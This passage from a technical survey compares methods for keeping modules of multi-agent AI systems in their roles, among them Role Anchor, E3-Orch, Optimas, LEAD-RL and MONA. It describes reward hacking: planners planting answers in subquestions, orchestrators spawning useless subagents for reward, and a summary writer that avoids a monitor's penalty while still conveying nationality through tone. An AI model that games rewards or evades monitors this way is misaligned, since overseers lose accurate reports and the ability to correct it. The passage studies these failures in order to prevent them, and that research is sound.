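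Role Anchor also relies on the model having understood its role before training. The Decomposer's neutral prompt already included instructions to write two to four subquestions with placeholders, so the role prompt mainly added the Mount Everest example and its rule against writing in an answer. Before training, the base model planted answers in 13% of subquestions with the role prompt and in 21% with the neutral one. This is a modest effect to preserve, and if the model had misunderstood the rule, the penalty would have preserved the misunderstanding. Cao and colleagues recommend checking before training that the two prompts produce different behavior, and rewriting the role prompt if they don't. Developers can also teach the role before anchoring it. The Reader's frozen copy was made after imitation training, when the Reader already followed altered evidence much better than the base model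 did.

### What the penalty costs

The Reader needed only a light penalty. At $\lambda=0.02$, the weakest setting Cao and colleagues tried, it followed altered evidence 90% of the time, compared with 75% without a penalty. Stronger penalties lowered its accuracy without improving how well it followed evidence. The study's two sets of accuracy figures conflict, so the Reader may have lost about seven points of accuracy or none.

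The Decomposer lost far more accuracy, 20 to 25 points at the strongest setting, $\lambda=1.0$. Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a penalty this strong pushed it to find a legitimate way of splitting questions, which might explain why it did better there than at the middle settings.

Role Anchor also needs extra passes through the frozen copy, which added about 22% to training time for the Reader's system and 18% for the Decomposer's.

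To test whether the penalty only slows learning, Cao and colleagues compared the weight changes from one epoch to the next using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.36 without the penalty and 0.07 with it for the Decomposer, and 0.32 and 0.20 for the Reader. The researchers then averaged the unpenalised changes from the epochs of fastest drift to get a drift direction. The Decomposer's changes had a similarity of 0.50 to this direction without the penalty and −0.06 with it. The Reader's figures were 0.22 and 0.006.

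The researchers conclude that Role Anchor steers learning away from drift and doesn't merely suppress it, but the evidence for this is limited. They calculated the drift direction from some of the unpenalised changes, so those changes were bound to resemble it. Two unrelated changes to thousands of weights also have a similarity near zero, so the Decomposer's figures would be just as low if it had learned almost nothing consistent. The evidence from the Reader is better, because its penalised changes still had some direction in common.

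Role Anchor works only if the developer can read the model's probabilities and train its weights. A company whose planner uses another company's model through an online service can't use it, and neither can a developer who improves a system by rewriting its prompts.

### Rewarding a well-formed plan

Another approach rewards the planner for the plan itself. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator that sets one intermediate goal at a time, writes a plan for it and sends the subtasks to frozen executors. Each decision earns separate rewards for performance, cost and completeness. The completeness reward is 1 if the output has all the required fields and the plan runs successfully, and 0 otherwise. When the output is a plan, its steps must also have no circular dependencies, and each step must name an available executor.

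The performance reward starts from $n$ attempts that follow a decision, of which $k$ succeed:

$$R_{\text{perf}}=1-\frac{B(k+1,\,2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\,n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed all $n$ times, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. It is 0.5 when every attempt fails and approaches 1 as successes accumulate.

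In the opening section's example, the honest plan for the Namibia question succeeded in two of four attempts, and the plan with Sam Nujoma's name succeeded in all four. Their performance rewards would be 0.92 and nearly 1. Both plans are complete, so both earn 1 for completeness. The method subtracts the group average from each reward, so both have a completeness advantage of zero, and the completeness reward can't offset the higher performance reward for planting the name. If the planted name also saves the executor some work, that plan also gets a higher cost reward.

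E3-Orch scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest competing method across seven benchmarks. Those gains come from the whole method, which also compares alternative decisions from the same starting point. The completeness reward is meant only to discourage plans that the software can't run.

### Giving each module its own reward

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train a separate reward for each module in a system:

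1. They run the system up to a module and sample two outputs from it.
2. They run the rest of the system several times with each output and label the one with the higher average final score as better.
3. A reward model learns to rank outputs in the same way.
4. They improve the module against this reward, by training its weights or rewriting its prompt, and keep the change only if the final score rises on a small validation set.
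5. They update the reward models with fresh comparisons, since a change to one module alters what the others should do.

Optimas achieved an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best competing method across five systems. On HotpotQA questions, its score rose from 33.8 to 50.5. Its reward models picked the output with the better expected result 78% of the time, while GPT-4o did no better than chance when it judged the outputs from 20 examples.

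Optimas was designed to solve the credit assignment problem, and it can't protect roles. The reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever raises the final score, so in the Namibia example it would score the subquestion with Sam Nujoma's name higher. The HotpotQA system shows a harmless version of this. Extra words in answers lowered the final score, so the answer module's reward model came to score short outputs higher, and the optimised prompt then limited their length, even though brevity wasn't part of the module's role.

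Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, judge a module's work separately from the final answer. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains a main agent and its subagents together on research questions. After each attempt, a stronger model reads every subagent's report alongside the subagent's instructions, the evidence it found and the correct answer, then labels the report helpful, harmful or neutral. A report can be helpful without containing the answer. In one example, subagents checked five cricket matches against a list of clues, and a well-supported report that ruled out a match would count as helpful.

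The label then filters the attempt's advantage, $A$:

$$g(c,A)=\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{if helpful}\\ A & \text{if neutral}\\ \min(A,0) & \text{if harmful}\end{cases}$$

Suppose one of four attempts at a question succeeds. Once divided by the group's standard deviation, the advantage is +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. A helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58, and a misleading report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73. The method then scales these values down so that subagents count for less than the main agent and an attempt with many subagents doesn't dominate training.

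The table shows BrowseComp results for a 124-billion-parameter model. The last column counts the steps in the longest chain of work that had to happen in sequence.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent trained on results, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents trained on a shared score | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
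| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Under a shared score, the proportion of helpful reports fell below its level after imitation, and filtering the credit reversed this. The drop is one of the few published cases in which a measure of a module's own work got worse under a shared final score. However, the judge's labels were used both in training and to measure quality, which gave LEAD-RL an advantage on that measure. The accuracy gain over imitation is small, about 13 more correct answers on a benchmark of 1,266 questions.

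LEAD-RL protects the subagents' role better than the main agent's. The judge treats a correct answer without evidence as neutral, which is the right response to a subagent that answers from memory. But a neutral report in a successful attempt keeps its full positive credit, so training still rewards answering from memory. The main agent always gets the attempt's whole advantage, and nobody grades its instructions. For example, if it asked a subagent to confirm that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Sam Nujoma, the subagent could find supporting evidence and earn a "helpful" label.

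Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, use feedback from subagents to train the orchestrator. They argue that scores for format, or from a model applying a rubric, give a planner little guidance on how to improve. In their system, a subagent can pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer goal, another tool or a bigger budget. During training, the orchestrator's own model decides whether the original instructions caused the problem and, if so, writes advice for improving them. The orchestrator then learns to write, without the advice, what the same model would have written with it. It is also trained on the final reward. Small orchestrators trained this way succeeded 10% more often on average than those trained with existing methods.

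This feedback should make instructions clearer, but it would miss planted answers. A subagent asked "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has a clear, easy question, so it has no problem to report.

### Can a module game a score for good structure?

The loan experiment is the most direct test. The monitor penalized the summary writer for departing from its role, and the summary writer avoided nearly all of the penalty while still passing on the nationality. A module can therefore get an almost perfect score for its conduct without doing its job. The experiment doesn't show that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

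Simpler scores are easier to satisfy. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could earn its delegation reward by creating subagents that have nothing useful to do. In E3-Orch, a plan that gives the entire Namibia question to one executor would count as complete, even though it doesn't divide the work. Yang and colleagues' fixed message formats have a similar weakness, because a Planner whose messages have no field for an answer can still work out the answer.

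A judge with access to the correct answer, as in LEAD-RL, is harder to fool about facts. But this requires questions with known answers, and developers most need to trust the plan when nobody knows the answer.

MONA weakens the planner's incentive to fool the judge. The planner can still earn approval for a plan that only looks good, but it gains nothing extra from the plan's effect on the executor's score. In the other methods, the final score also reaches the planner, so a planner that uses a trick the judge misses gets both approval and credit for the correct answer.

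| Method | What it protects | Who or what judges | Main cost | How a planted answer could get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Earlier steps, from pressure to raise later rewards | An overseer who predicts whether a step will help | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee | The overseer thinks it is useful |
| Role Anchor | The effect of the role prompt on a module's predictions | A frozen copy from before reinforcement learning | 20 to 25 points of accuracy for the Decomposer and at most about 7 for the Reader, plus about 20% more training time | The model's default wording changes while the prompt's effect stays the same |
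| E3-Orch's completeness reward | Plans that the software can run | A program | A check on every plan | The plan is valid |
| LEAD-RL | Useful and well-supported reports from subagents | A stronger model that knows the answer | A judgement on every report, and questions with known answers | Nobody grades the main agent's instructions |
| Optimas | Each module's contribution to the final score, whatever its role | A reward model trained on final scores | Repeated runs of the system | The reward model prefers it |
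| Feng and colleagues' method | Clear instructions and suitable tools | The subagents and the orchestrator's own model | Extra messages, and a review of each request | The subagent has no difficulty to report |

Developers could also combine these methods. For the Namibia question, an overseer could approve or reject the planner's subquestions under an explicit rule against planted answers, and only the executor would learn from the final score. None of these papers tests this combination on a planner and an executor. A weak executor would probably hurt performance, as it did for the penalised Decomposer.

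An easier precaution might be to train the executor first. In the earlier example of how planting spreads, the pressure to plant was proportional to the gap between the success rates of planted and honest plans. An executor that answers "Who succeeded #1?" nearly as reliably as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would shrink that gap, leaving less pressure for any penalty or overseer to counter.
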